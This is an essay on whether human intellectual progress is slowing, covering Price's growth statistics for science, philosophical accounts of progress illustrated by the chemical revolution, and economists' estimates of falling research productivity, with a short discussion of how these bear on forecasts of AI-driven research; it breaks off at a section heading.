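# Whether human intellectual progress is slowing, and how to compare it with machine progress

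## What the question asks, and the four quantities it mixes up

Intellectual progress is growth in what people or machines know, can explain or can solve, though accounts differ on which of these matters most. Historians and sociologists of science have long asked whether human progress is slowing, and economists took up the question more recently. It arises because the number of people and the amount of money in research have grown enormously over the past century, yet many observers see no matching growth in results. Others see no slowdown. People now also ask how the human pace compares with that of machines, because AI systems do research and in 2026 settled famous open problems in mathematics.

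People disagree partly because "slowing" can mean that researchers together make fewer discoveries each year, that knowledge grows by a smaller percentage than it used to, or that each researcher discovers less. A field can slow in one sense while speeding up in another.

### Three centuries of exponential growth

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who helped found its statistical study, gave the classic account of how research grows. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he reported that measures of the scientific literature and the scientific workforce double every 10 to 15 years. The rate varied between fields and countries, but he found it strikingly regular worldwide from Newton's day almost to the 1960s. This growth is exponential, meaning that each year adds a constant percentage of the existing total, so the yearly additions keep getting larger. Doubling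 every 15 years for three centuries makes twenty doublings, which multiply the size of science by about a million.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling time of 18 years instead of 15, growth over the same three centuries is only about 100,000-fold, which is the estimate in Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield's foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. That book also contains Price's best-known remark, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists in history are alive today. The remark follows from the growth rate. If the number of people who have ever entered science doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold in 45 years, roughly a working life, so seven in eight of them entered within that span. The same would have been true in 1763, so a sense that science has never been so crowded is no evidence that anything has changed.

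Price also offered an explanation for the regularity. The average paper receives about one citation each year after it appears, and each new paper cites about twelve earlier ones. An archive of 1,200 papers therefore receives about 1,200 citations a year, which corresponds to about 100 new papers, or growth of roughly 8%. This is partly bookkeeping, since every citation one paper receives is a reference in another. The calculation shows that the rates are consistent with one another, but not whether the new papers contain as much as the old ones did.

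Price did not expect the growth to last. He thought that the richest countries had begun to fall short of the old curve around 1950, and that going from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, which put the "virtual breakdown" no later than about 1995. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, a study of how well science as an institution withstands strain, observes that growth has conspicuously not reached the ceiling yet. That is correct for the world as a whole, but Price had allowed for it. He expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling while growth slowed in the leading nations.

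Recent figures roughly fit that pattern. The number of full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023, a rate that doubles the total in about 16 years, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The number per million people rose from 1,141 to 1,486 over that period, bringing the total to about 12 million in 2023. Growth was 5.7% a year in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 2.9% in Europe and Northern America. *Indicators 2026* (2026), from NCSES, the US federal statistics centre for science and engineering, puts world output at 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024. China and India account for most of the increase since 2014, while Japan's output has fallen and that of the United States has slipped since its 2021 peak.

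### The puzzle

The number of papers or researchers does not measure the number of discoveries. As Sobkowicz writes, "Exponential growth of output is not exponential growth of discovery." In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) call the gap between output and discovery the production-progress paradox.

Some of the growth in papers comes from changes in what databases count. They cover more journals than they used to and now include conference papers and preprints. Paper mills, which produce fraudulent articles and sell the authorship, also add to the total. Sobkowicz thinks the distortion from such things is limited. That may be true for now, but NCSES cites an estimate that the output of paper mills doubles every 1.5 years, and at that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in 15 years.

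People who agree about the counts still disagree about how much progress they represent. *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, by the science writer John Horgan in Scientific American, describes a two-day meeting of about twenty people on the subject. It was partly inspired by economists' findings that research effort is rising while research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, is falling. Some biologists at the meeting scoffed. They insisted that discovery was if anything speeding up, and pointed to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve cells with light. Horgan agreed that genetics and neuroscience were producing findings, but asked what purpose those findings served.

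### Four quantities

Suppose for the moment that results are things one can count, and that each counts the same. Four quantities then describe a field:

- The **stock of knowledge**, *S*, is the number of results the field has accumulated.
- The **new results per year**, *N*, are what the field adds to the stock in a year.
- The **growth rate of the stock** is *N* divided by *S*, usually given as a percentage.
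- The **results per researcher** are *N* divided by *R*, the number of researchers.

At one date, an imaginary field has 1,000 researchers, a stock of 2,000 results, and 100 new results a year. At a later date, it has 8,000 researchers, a stock of 8,000 results, and 200 new results a year.

| Quantity | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of knowledge | 2,000 | 8,000 | four times as large |
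| New results per year | 100 | 200 | doubled |
| Growth rate of the stock | 5% | 2.5% | halved |
| Results per researcher per year | 0.1 | 0.025 | a quarter of what it was |

Whether the field is slowing depends on the measure. Its yearly count of discoveries is the highest it has ever been, but its percentage growth rate has halved and its output per researcher has fallen by three quarters. The example is plausible. At an average of about 150 new results a year, the field needs some forty years to add 6,000 results. Its workforce doubles three times in that period, or about once every 13 years, which is well inside Price's range.

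The stock is the least informative of the four. It falls only if people forget or refute old results faster than they find new ones, so "we know more than ever" is nearly always true and doesn't show whether progress is slowing. The growth rate misleads in the opposite direction, because it can fall while yearly output holds steady. If the field had kept producing 100 results a year, its stock would have reached 4,000 after twenty years and its growth rate would have dropped to 2.5%, even though no one was doing worse work. To keep growing at 5% with a stock of 8,000, the field would need 400 new results a year. A steady percentage is a demanding standard because it requires yearly output to grow as fast as the stock does.

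Results per researcher depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would produce half of the literature and probably 70 to 80% of its important content. If that is roughly right, a growing profession consists more and more of people who publish little, and the average can fall while the most productive researchers do as well as ever. Economists who report falling research productivity also often divide the *growth rate*, rather than the number of results, by research effort. Both ratios correctly describe the imaginary field, where over forty years results per researcher fall fourfold and the growth rate per researcher falls sixteenfold, because eight times as many people now produce half the growth rate.

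Even careful papers can cause the same confusion. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) checked Price's findings against four large publication databases. They found overall growth of 4.10% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years, with five periods of differing growth that they relate to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The databases supplied the number of publications in each year, but they fitted their curves to the running total, which they call the "number of publications" for simplicity. Their method section explains this, but a reader who sees the 4.10% elsewhere can easily mistake it for growth in yearly output.

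Confusing growth in the stock with growth in yearly output causes errors when the pace of growth changes, which is the case in dispute. Under steady exponential growth, both grow at the same percentage rate. Over its forty years, the imaginary field's stock grows by about 3.5% a year on average and its yearly output by about 1.7%, so mistaking one figure for the other gives an error of about a factor of two.

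Price suspected that raw counts were the wrong scale. He suggested that an author finds the step from a first paper to a second about as hard as the step from the 100th to the 200th, so that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the number of papers. He conjectured that the stature of a whole literature might follow the same rule, much as sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. On that scale, every doubling is an equal step, and exponential growth in papers amounts to linear progress. This would largely resolve the puzzle, because science would be advancing at an even pace while each step required twice as many people as the last. However, the difficulty of writing papers is a weak guide to how much they add to knowledge.

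Separating the four quantities reduces the disagreement at Horgan's meeting. The biologists were talking about new results per year and the economists about the yield on effort, so both can be right. But Horgan himself doubted whether the findings were of a kind that matters. None of the four quantities can answer that, because measuring any of them requires already knowing what to count as a result.

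### Why forecasters of AI care

People who forecast AI use the human record in two ways, the first of which is as a yardstick. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which humans. Testing a claim that machines do research as well or as fast as people requires a human rate for comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI leaders have predicted a century of scientific progress within the next decade. In the imaginary field, a century of progress from the later date is 20,000 results if yearly output stays at 200, or about 86,500 if the stock keeps growing at 2.5% a year. Two forecasters could therefore both predict a century of progress in a decade and differ more than fourfold in how many results they expect.

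The human record is also an input to models of how far AI could speed up research. Such models usually contain an idea production function, a formula that gives the growth rate of knowledge or technology from research effort and the level already reached. To set its terms, modellers have to look at how much extra effort raised output in the past. In the imaginary field, eight times as many researchers produced twice the yearly output. If AI now multiplied research effort by eight again, almost overnight, the effect would depend on why output per researcher had fallen. If results had become harder to find as the stock of knowledge grew, output would at first jump from 200 a year to about 1,600, because the stock would not yet have grown further, and then tail off. If researchers had instead been duplicating one another's work and getting in one another's way, output would only double again,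 to 400. The historical figures are the same in both cases, so a measured slowdown is of little use to forecasters unless they know its cause.

To judge the claims about human and machine progress, one first has to define progress, because every count of results depends on the definition. The next step is to measure it, naming the quantity each time. Only then is it worth looking for the causes of any slowdown the measurements support, and for how AI would affect those causes. The comparison between people and machines comes last. The human baseline, meaning the human performance a machine is compared with, has to be fixed before then, because a lone expert, a team and a whole profession with its tools set very different standards.

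## Deciding what counts as progress: accumulation, problem solving and conceptual revolution

Every result counted the same in the imaginary field, but measuring progress in a real one requires deciding what a result is and how much each one adds. Philosophers of science disagree about how to decide this. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* compares the four main proposals: science progresses when theories get closer to the truth, when they solve more problems, when knowledge accumulates, or when understanding grows. All four concern improvement in theories and other descriptions of the world, so better funding or training may contribute to progress but is not itself progress.

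Few philosophers settle for the simple view that science progresses whenever someone discovers a truth, and Dellsén uses the history of the atom to show why. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, Thomson put electrons inside them, Rutherford added a nucleus, and Bohr restricted the electrons to fixed energies. Each theory improved on the one before, even though all of them are strictly speaking false.

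The chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century, when chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen, is a harder test. Almost everyone agrees that chemistry progressed, but the accounts differ on how much and when.

### From phlogiston to oxygen

Chemists now hold that things combine with oxygen when they burn or rust. Around 1770, most chemists followed Georg Stahl in believing that burning and rusting things lose an inflammable principle called phlogiston. In *A estrutura conceitual da revolução química*, the Portuguese translation of a 1990 paper, the philosopher Thagard (2007) shows how much chemists used this idea to explain. In their view, sulphur burned because it contained phlogiston. A metal consisted of phlogiston and a calx, the powdery substance now called an oxide, and smelting worked because burning charcoal gave its phlogiston to the ore. Breathing carried phlogiston out of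 the body, so air that was already full of it could not support life.

In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, as metals do when they turn to calx. He suspected that they take up air. In 1774 he still could not tell whether they took up all of the air or only part, and thought Stahl's phlogiston theory might be right as well. By 1777 he had settled on one especially breathable part, which he later named oxygen, but he offered his theory only as the more probable hypothesis. He avoided a fight over phlogiston for several years. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, he turned aggressive only after the 1783 discovery that water is a compound, and attacked phlogiston openly in 1785. Thagard dates the attack to about 1783. Lavoisier's textbook followed in 1789.

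Lavoisier's own system had serious faults, two of which Chang stresses in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid does not. He also believed that heat is a fluid, caloric, which oxygen gas releases when something burns in it. Gunpowder was an awkward case for this theory because it burns well without surrounding oxygen gas.

### Closer to the truth, or more knowledge

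The philosopher Karl Popper held that science can approach the truth through a series of false theories. He defined a theory as closer to the truth than its rival if it has all the rival's true consequences, has no false consequences that the rival lacks, and has either more true consequences or fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose a false theory gains a new true consequence, *t*. It already has some false consequence, *f*, so it also gains a new false consequence, "*t* and *f*". For a similar reason, it cannot lose false consequences without losing true ones.

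The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto used distances instead. He starts from a question with a list of possible answers, exactly one of them true. A theory rules out some answers and leaves others open, and its truthlikeness is

*Tr* = 1 − (*a* × *D*min + *b* × *D*sum).

*D*min is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer the theory leaves open. *D*sum is the sum of the distances from the truth to all the answers the theory leaves open, divided by the same sum for every answer on the list. The weights *a* and *b* express how much one cares about coming close to the truth and about excluding answers far from it, respectively.

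Counting results can mislead as a measure of progress, because learning something true can move a theory further from the truth. Niiniluoto's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Progress* (2002), gives an example. Suppose there are 8 planets, and astronomers who believe the number is 9 or 20 learn, correctly, that it is 8 or 20. They combine the two and conclude that it is 20. Niiniluoto's measure of closeness to the truth penalizes a theory for the distance between the truth and its closest answer (weighted by *a*) and for the combined distance of all the answers it allows (weighted by *b*). If the possible answers run from 0 to 20, distances are fractions of 20, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.25, the original theory scores about 0.95 and the new one 0.67, which is lower than the 0.75 for complete ignorance.

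Nobody can calculate *Tr* while the true answer is unknown, so Niiniluoto separates real progress from estimated progress. Estimated progress is the average of *Tr* over the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the evidence. Any slowdown that people measure is in estimated progress.

By this standard, chemistry made a large gain in explaining what things are made of. Lavoisier was right that metals are simple substances and that calxes and water are compounds. He was wrong about acids, and on heat, caloric does not seem much nearer the truth than phlogiston. The overall gain depends on how much weight each question gets. It may also depend on the language used to compare the theories because, as Miller has argued, the same step can bring a theory closer to the truth in one vocabulary and take it further away in another.

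Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, and that knowledge requires good grounds as well as truth. His main example is the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced that he had discovered "N-rays" from unreliable observations. N-rays do not exist, but Bird thinks Blondlot would have made no progress even if he had happened to be right. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, replies that a change of belief can be progressive without justification. On this view, good evidence helps scientists reach true theories but is not part of what progress is.

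On Bird's account, chemistry progressed fairly steadily from 1772, and much of the credit goes to people who made their discoveries while still believing in phlogiston. Carl Wilhelm Scheele first made chlorine, Joseph Priestley isolated the gas that Lavoisier would call oxygen, and Henry Cavendish produced water by exploding hydrogen with it. Lavoisier's complete system was false and so could never be knowledge. Bird's remedy for false theories is to credit scientists with a weaker claim that is true, such as that the theory holds approximately. This works for Newton's mechanics but less well for theories that scientists rejected. Niiniluoto objects that astronomers did not go on believing that Ptolemy's theory was approximately true, nor did chemists go on believing this of Stahl's.

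### Kuhn's cycle, and the problems a revolution loses

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, made the break between Stahl and Lavoisier a standard example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described research as a cycle. During normal science, researchers use a shared paradigm, meaning a set of concepts, methods and model solutions, to solve puzzles. Findings that do not fit the paradigm are called anomalies. If serious anomalies persist, the field enters a crisis in which researchers begin to doubt the paradigm and try rivals. In a conceptual revolution, the field replaces its basic concepts with those of a rival paradigm, and normal science resumes.

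Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they have no complete common measure. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, and partly about what words mean. Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", a name nobody can use literally without accepting that phlogiston exists. Kuhn concluded that evidence and logic never quite force scientists to switch paradigms. In a passage about holdouts like Priestley, which Chang quotes, he wrote that the historian "will not find a point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific."

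But the gap was only partial. Thagard points out that Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about many observations and techniques, and that Lavoisier could speak the language of phlogiston when he needed to. Kuhn later accepted that a scientist can learn both languages, although he still denied that anyone can translate one fully into the other.

Kuhn also noticed that science loses some explanations in a revolution. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain this, and for a long time chemists stopped asking the question. Philosophers call such cases Kuhn-losses. The explanation of energy may be another. Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists accepted oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston to explain what people would now call energy.

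Despite the losses, Kuhn thought that science progresses through revolutions. He held that a new paradigm keeps "a relatively large part" of the old one's ability to solve problems (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and solves additional problems. He measured this progress by how far a field had come from its starting point, and rejected the idea that it is heading towards a final truth.

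Larry Laudan defined a theory's effectiveness as the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and of the conceptual problems it creates, such as internal contradictions. He counted a problem as an anomaly when the theory fails to solve it but a rival does. He deliberately left truth out because he thought nobody can tell whether a theory is true, and he wanted a standard that scientists could apply.

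The rule is awkward to apply to chemistry in the mid-1780s. By then Cavendish had a revised phlogiston theory in which hydrogen was water with added phlogiston and oxygen was water without it. Both his theory and Lavoisier's could explain why hydrogen and oxygen make water, and why iron rusting in water gives off hydrogen. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that phlogiston "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory, and Chang doubts that anyone can improve on that assessment without an agreed measure of how well each theory fitted the facts. If Chang is right, the net number of problems solved had barely changed when Lavoisier began his attack on phlogiston. Most of the gain came later, as chemists used the new system.

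There is no such index partly because problems are hard to count. Working out the orbit of Mars could count as solving one problem or an unlimited number, because the solution also tells us where Mars will be at any given moment. Leaving truth out creates a worse difficulty. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and under Laudan's rule a theory that explained this non-existent effect could count as progress. I think this is a good reason to require truth in any count of solved problems, even though it brings back the difficulty Laudan wanted to avoid.

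### Understanding

Dellsén argues that science progresses through understanding, when scientists can correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world. They need not have good grounds for the explanation, or even believe it. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, with a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress at once, while on Bird's account it would not count until there was evidence for the theory. By contrast, someone who learns that births outside Berlin's city hospitals rose along with the local stork population gains knowledge but no understanding. Bird answers with cases where plain fact-gathering looks like progress, such as cataloguing stars or discovering X-rays.

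Dellsén's account dates the advance in chemistry to 1777, when Lavoisier could explain burning and rusting in the same, broadly correct way, although he admitted he had not proved his explanation. He was wrong about what produces the heat of a fire, and understanding of that subject did not improve until the next century.

### Why one system of concepts replaces another

Kuhn compared a revolution to a switch in perception, like the moment when a drawing of a cube seems to flip and a different face comes to the front. Thagard thought that this made it a mystery how anyone gets from one system to the other. He draws a field's concepts as a network with several kinds of link: a canary is a *kind* of bird, a beak is a *part* of a bird, canaries are as a *rule* yellow, and Tweety is an *instance* of a canary. His book *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) ranks changes to such a network by how radical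 they are. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, merge two of his nine grades and give these eight:

1. Adding an instance: that blob in the distance is a whale.
2. Adding a rule: whales eat sardines.
3. Adding a part: whales have spleens.
4. Adding a kind: a dolphin is a kind of whale.
5. Adding a concept, such as "sound wave".
6. Collapsing a distinction, as Darwin did with species and varieties.
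7. Reorganising a hierarchy, as when Darwin moved humans in among the animals.
8. Changing the principle behind a hierarchy, as when Darwin classified by descent instead of by form.

The chemical revolution reorganized existing concepts as well as adding to them. Stahl had considered a calx part of a metal, but Lavoisier reversed the relation and made the metal part of the calx. Chemists also reclassified water from an element to a compound. They could not make these changes one at a time and keep the rest of the system as it was.

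According to Thagard, the new system won because it had more explanatory coherence. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out seven principles of such coherence. Coherence is mutual. A hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains and with other hypotheses that help to explain them. This coherence is weaker when the explanation needs more hypotheses. Analogous explanations support each other. Observations have some credibility of their own. Contradictory statements are incoherent with each other, and so are unconnected explanations of the same fact. A statement's acceptability depends on how well it coheres with all the others, and is reduced if much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained.

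His computer program ECHO applies the principles. Each statement has a value between −1 (reject) and 1 (accept), usually starting at 0. Links between coherent statements have a strength of up to 0.04, and links between conflicting ones a strength of −0.06. Observations also have a link to a special unit whose value is always 1. In each round the program adds up a statement's inputs, each being a neighbour's value times the strength of the link. When the total is positive,

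new value = 0.95 × old value + input × (1 − old value).

The program repeats this until the values settle. An observation with no other links settles at about 0.44, so it needs support from the rest of the network to come near full acceptance. Because all the values change together, a whole set of hypotheses can gain acceptance while a rival set loses it. Thagard uses this to explain why a revolution that took years to prepare seems sudden.

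Thagard applied ECHO to Lavoisier's own argument of 1783. This shows that the argument was coherent, but Lavoisier, a party to the dispute, chose the evidence. A fair comparison would also include gunpowder and hydrochloric acid. The number of hypotheses each theory needs is also open to dispute. The philosopher Andrew Pyle judged Lavoisier's theory simpler because it explained burning with three factors where the compromise theories used four. Chang replies that Lavoisier also had a separate substance for light, and that the count could be four for Lavoisier and three for the compromise theories.

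Coherence does help explain who changed sides. Richard Kirwan defended phlogiston in print, and Lavoisier and his colleagues answered him chapter by chapter. Thagard thinks the exchange made Kirwan learn the new system well enough to see its strength, and Kirwan had conceded by 1792. Priestley never used the system enough to see its strength. Thagard writes that most chemists had converted by about 1789. Chang thinks this overstates both the speed and the agreement, and lists 24 people, including the young Humphry Davy, who resisted, wavered or later rejected parts of Lavoisier's system. Three of them died before Lavoisier's 1789 textbook appeared, but the rest are enough to show that the change was slower than usually described.

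### Which measure fits which account

| What progress is | When chemistry progressed most | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to truth | As the oxygen theory took over, with deductions for heat and acids | Experts' judgement, in hindsight, of how wrong the old theory was |
| Accumulated knowledge | Steadily from 1772, in both camps | Stock of well-supported results |
| Problems solved | Mostly after the mid-1780s | Problems solved, minus those lost or left open |
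| Growing understanding | Around 1777 | Experts' judgement of what the field can now explain |
| Conceptual revolution | From about 1777 into the 1790s | Displacement of earlier work |

A field can therefore slow down on one measure and not on another. Suppose physicists found the complete and true general theory of their subject. They could get no closer to the truth at that level, which is roughly what believers in an "end of science" have in mind. But Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude*, argues that progress could continue, because physicists could keep using the theory for new predictions and applications. Niiniluoto replies that each new prediction is a question on which they can get closer to the truth. Either way, the number of solved problems would keep rising long after the last fundamental discovery.

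Displacement is especially easy to misread. The disruption index is one attempt to measure it, based on whether later papers cite a work instead of its sources. If Kuhn's cycle is right, displacement should be low whenever normal science is going well, so a low score is consistent with either a healthy field or a stagnant one. Citations also cannot show whether a change was an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a publication with great impact may have moved its field in the wrong direction.

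Even measuring the stock of results depends on deciding which ones matter. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that the number of important publications is the square root of the total. If so, Bornmann and colleagues' growth rate of 4.1% a year for all publications implies about 2% for important ones, which would double every 35 years instead of every 17. Niiniluoto calls Rescher's rule an alleged regularity, and it is too weak to base a forecast on. But it shows that the choice of which publications to count can halve the measured growth rate.

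The biologists at Horgan's meeting made such a choice when they pointed to gene editing and the control of nerve cells with light. Both are techniques, and Niiniluoto holds that new methods promote progress but are not progress themselves. The philosopher Heather Douglas defines progress as a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene, and by that definition few recent achievements count for more than these two. The choice of definition will also matter for machines, which could solve many problems without forming a new concept.

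### Whether anyone can count revolutions

If conceptual revolutions matter most, we could count them by decade to see whether they are becoming rarer, but one difficulty is deciding where a revolution begins and ends. Kuhn argued that even the discovery of oxygen has no single date, because Priestley had the gas but thought it was air without phlogiston, and Lavoisier thought it was a compound containing caloric. Thagard's grades help somewhat, because a historian could compare textbooks from two dates and record which kinds and parts had moved. Someone would still have to decide how much movement makes a revolution.

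The delay before anyone recognises a revolution is a bigger problem. In 1772 Lavoisier described his finding as one of the most interesting since Stahl, as a follower of Stahl might have done. An observer in 1780 would have had little reason to record a revolution. By 1796, 24 years after the first experiments, even Priestley, who thought the change a mistake, called it "so great, so sudden, and so general" that it had few if any equals. Alfred Wegener proposed his theory of continental drift in 1912, and it became part of plate tectonics about half a century later.

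Such delays can make a steady rate look like a decline. Suppose revolutions always begin at the same rate, and people recognise half of them after 25 years and the rest after 50. A historian counting in 2026 would find the full number for every decade up to 1976, half as many per decade from 1976 to 2001, and none since then. To avoid this, the historian would have to count, for every period, only the revolutions that people recognised within 25 years of their start. That requires knowing what scientists thought at the time as well as what textbooks say now, and it still gives no figure for the most recent 25 years.

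## Measuring results per unit of research effort

Nobody can count revolutions until decades after they begin, so economists choose a quantity that research improves, such as crop yield or the number of transistors on a chip, and compare its improvement with the research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. In nearly every case, research effort had risen steeply and research productivity, the improvement per unit of effort, had fallen.

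### How the calculation works

The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives the calculation in detail. It has three steps:

1. Choose an output and find its growth rate, in per cent a year.
2. Divide spending on research by the average income of men with a college degree. The answer is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which the economists call the effective number of researchers.
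3. Divide the growth rate by the effective number of researchers.

Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research when a graduate earns $100,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 200 effective researchers. Years later, the industry spends $120 million and a graduate earns $150,000, so it has 800 effective researchers. If its product improved by 2% a year at both dates, its research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

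Dividing research spending by wages has two advantages over counting researchers. Spending includes equipment and materials, and less able researchers count for less because they earn less. If spending were corrected only for consumer prices, a fixed team of researchers would cost more each year because better technology raises wages, and its productivity per dollar would seem to fall even if the team kept growth steady.

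The economists wanted to test whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate, as many models of economic growth assume. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. By 2014 the effective number of researchers working on chips had risen 18-fold. Since the growth rate had stayed the same, research productivity had fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

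The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. The lowest estimate for chips is eightfold, which is still a large fall. Bloom and colleagues got this figure by weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. For Intel alone, the fall was 347-fold, which led the blogger at Nintil to ask whether some companies had become worse at research. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its figure mostly reflects the firm's growth from almost nothing.

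US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research aimed at better corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall to 12-fold. Cotton is an exception on that broader definition, since research effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity went up.

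For medicine, the economists estimated how many years of life falling death rates had saved. They could not find research spending for each disease, so they measured effort by the number of scientific papers, which Price had counted as output. If scientists now split their work into more papers, this exaggerates the growth in effort. From 1975 to 2006, the productivity of cancer research fell 1.2-fold if we count all papers, but 4.8-fold if we count only papers on clinical trials. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved by each trial, per 100,000 people, dropped from more than eight to just over one.

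Drug research followed a similar pattern. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, for a fivefold fall over the whole period.

For the US economy, research results are measured by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and capital cannot account for. Economists treat total factor productivity as a rough measure of technology, though it also changes when workers and capital move between better and worse firms. Since the 1930s, its growth has slowed by a factor of less than two, while research effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity, which is growth divided by effort, has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years.

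The effort figure is broad, since it includes spending on software, books, music and films. However, *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of full-time-equivalent US researchers followed a very similar path. The fall in results per unit of effort is about as large or larger when researchers in other rich countries, China and Russia are also counted.

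### The idea production function

These findings fit a formula in which *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

The number *α* sets the scale: how much growth a given effort produces at a given level of technology.

The exponent *λ* describes how the growth rate changes when more people do research at the same time. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.75, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1 in their main results.

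The exponent *β* measures how much harder further growth becomes as technology advances. Each doubling of *A* divides research productivity by 2^*β*. Romer's model is the case where *β* is 0 and *λ* is 1.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of *A* gives an estimate of *β*. For chips this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the US economy it is 5.3% divided by just over 1.5%, or 3.4. Each doubling of transistor numbers therefore lowers research productivity by only 13%, while each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would lower it more than tenfold. Chip research still lost productivity faster per year because transistor numbers doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, while the economy's total factor productivity doubled fewer than two times in seven decades.

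Growth can be steady only if *S*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, so that the two cancel out. When *S* grows at a rate *g*S, *S*^*λ* grows at *λ* × *g*S. When *A* grows at a rate *g*A, *A*^*β* grows at *β* × *g*A. Setting these equal gives the steady state:

*g*A = (*λ* / *β*) × *g*S.

If *λ* is 1, *β* is 3.4 and research effort grows by 4.3% a year, technology grows by 4.3 / 3.4, or about 1.3% a year. That is a little below the average since the 1930s, as expected if growth has been slowing. Keeping growth at that average would have required effort to grow by more than 5% a year.

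This result is less sensitive to the wage figures than *β* is. If graduates' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than the main series shows, for example because colleges now admit less able students, Bloom and colleagues get a *β* of 2.5. Effort then grew by only 3.3% a year, so the result is still about 1.3% (3.3 / 2.5).

The formula has very different consequences from Romer's model. With these values, a permanent doubling of research effort would raise the growth rate for a while, but the rate would eventually return to where it started, leaving technology about 23% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate would halve in about twenty years and keep falling, though it would never reach zero.

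We can estimate the ratio of *λ* to *β* from a long period of steady growth, but not either number separately. If *λ* is 0.75, the US figures imply a *β* of about 2.7 instead of 3.4, and steady growth of about 1.2% instead of 1.3%. Past figures barely distinguish these two sets of values, as with the two explanations for the imaginary field. A sudden jump in research effort would distinguish them, because its immediate effect depends only on *λ*.

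### Rescher's logarithmic law

Nicholas Rescher, the philosopher who proposed the square-root rule for important publications, had a harsher rule for the very best work. In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, he argued that the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of the total effort spent so far:

*F* = *K* × log *R*,

where *F* is the number of first-rate results, *R* is all the effort spent to date and *K* is a constant. Suppose a field gets ten first-rate results as its total effort rises from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. It will need to reach 100,000 for the next ten. The cost of each result goes up from 900 researcher-years to 9,000.

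Under Rescher's law, as on Price's logarithmic scale, discoveries come at a steady pace if research effort grows exponentially, but each one takes more effort than the last. If effort grows 4.3% a year, the effort needed per discovery doubles about every 16 years.

Rescher's law also follows from the economists' formula if *λ* is 1 and every 1% improvement in technology counts as one result. Rearranging the formula shows that *A*^*β* rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's effort. Apart from a starting value, *A*^*β* is therefore proportional to all the effort ever spent. The logarithm of *A*, which rises by the same amount with each 1% improvement, is then 1/*β* times the logarithm of that total, plus a constant.

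The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the logarithm in each case could come from how results were counted. Rescher relied on someone's judgment of which discoveries were first-rate, and the economists chose to count equal percentage increases as equal results.

### What counts as one idea

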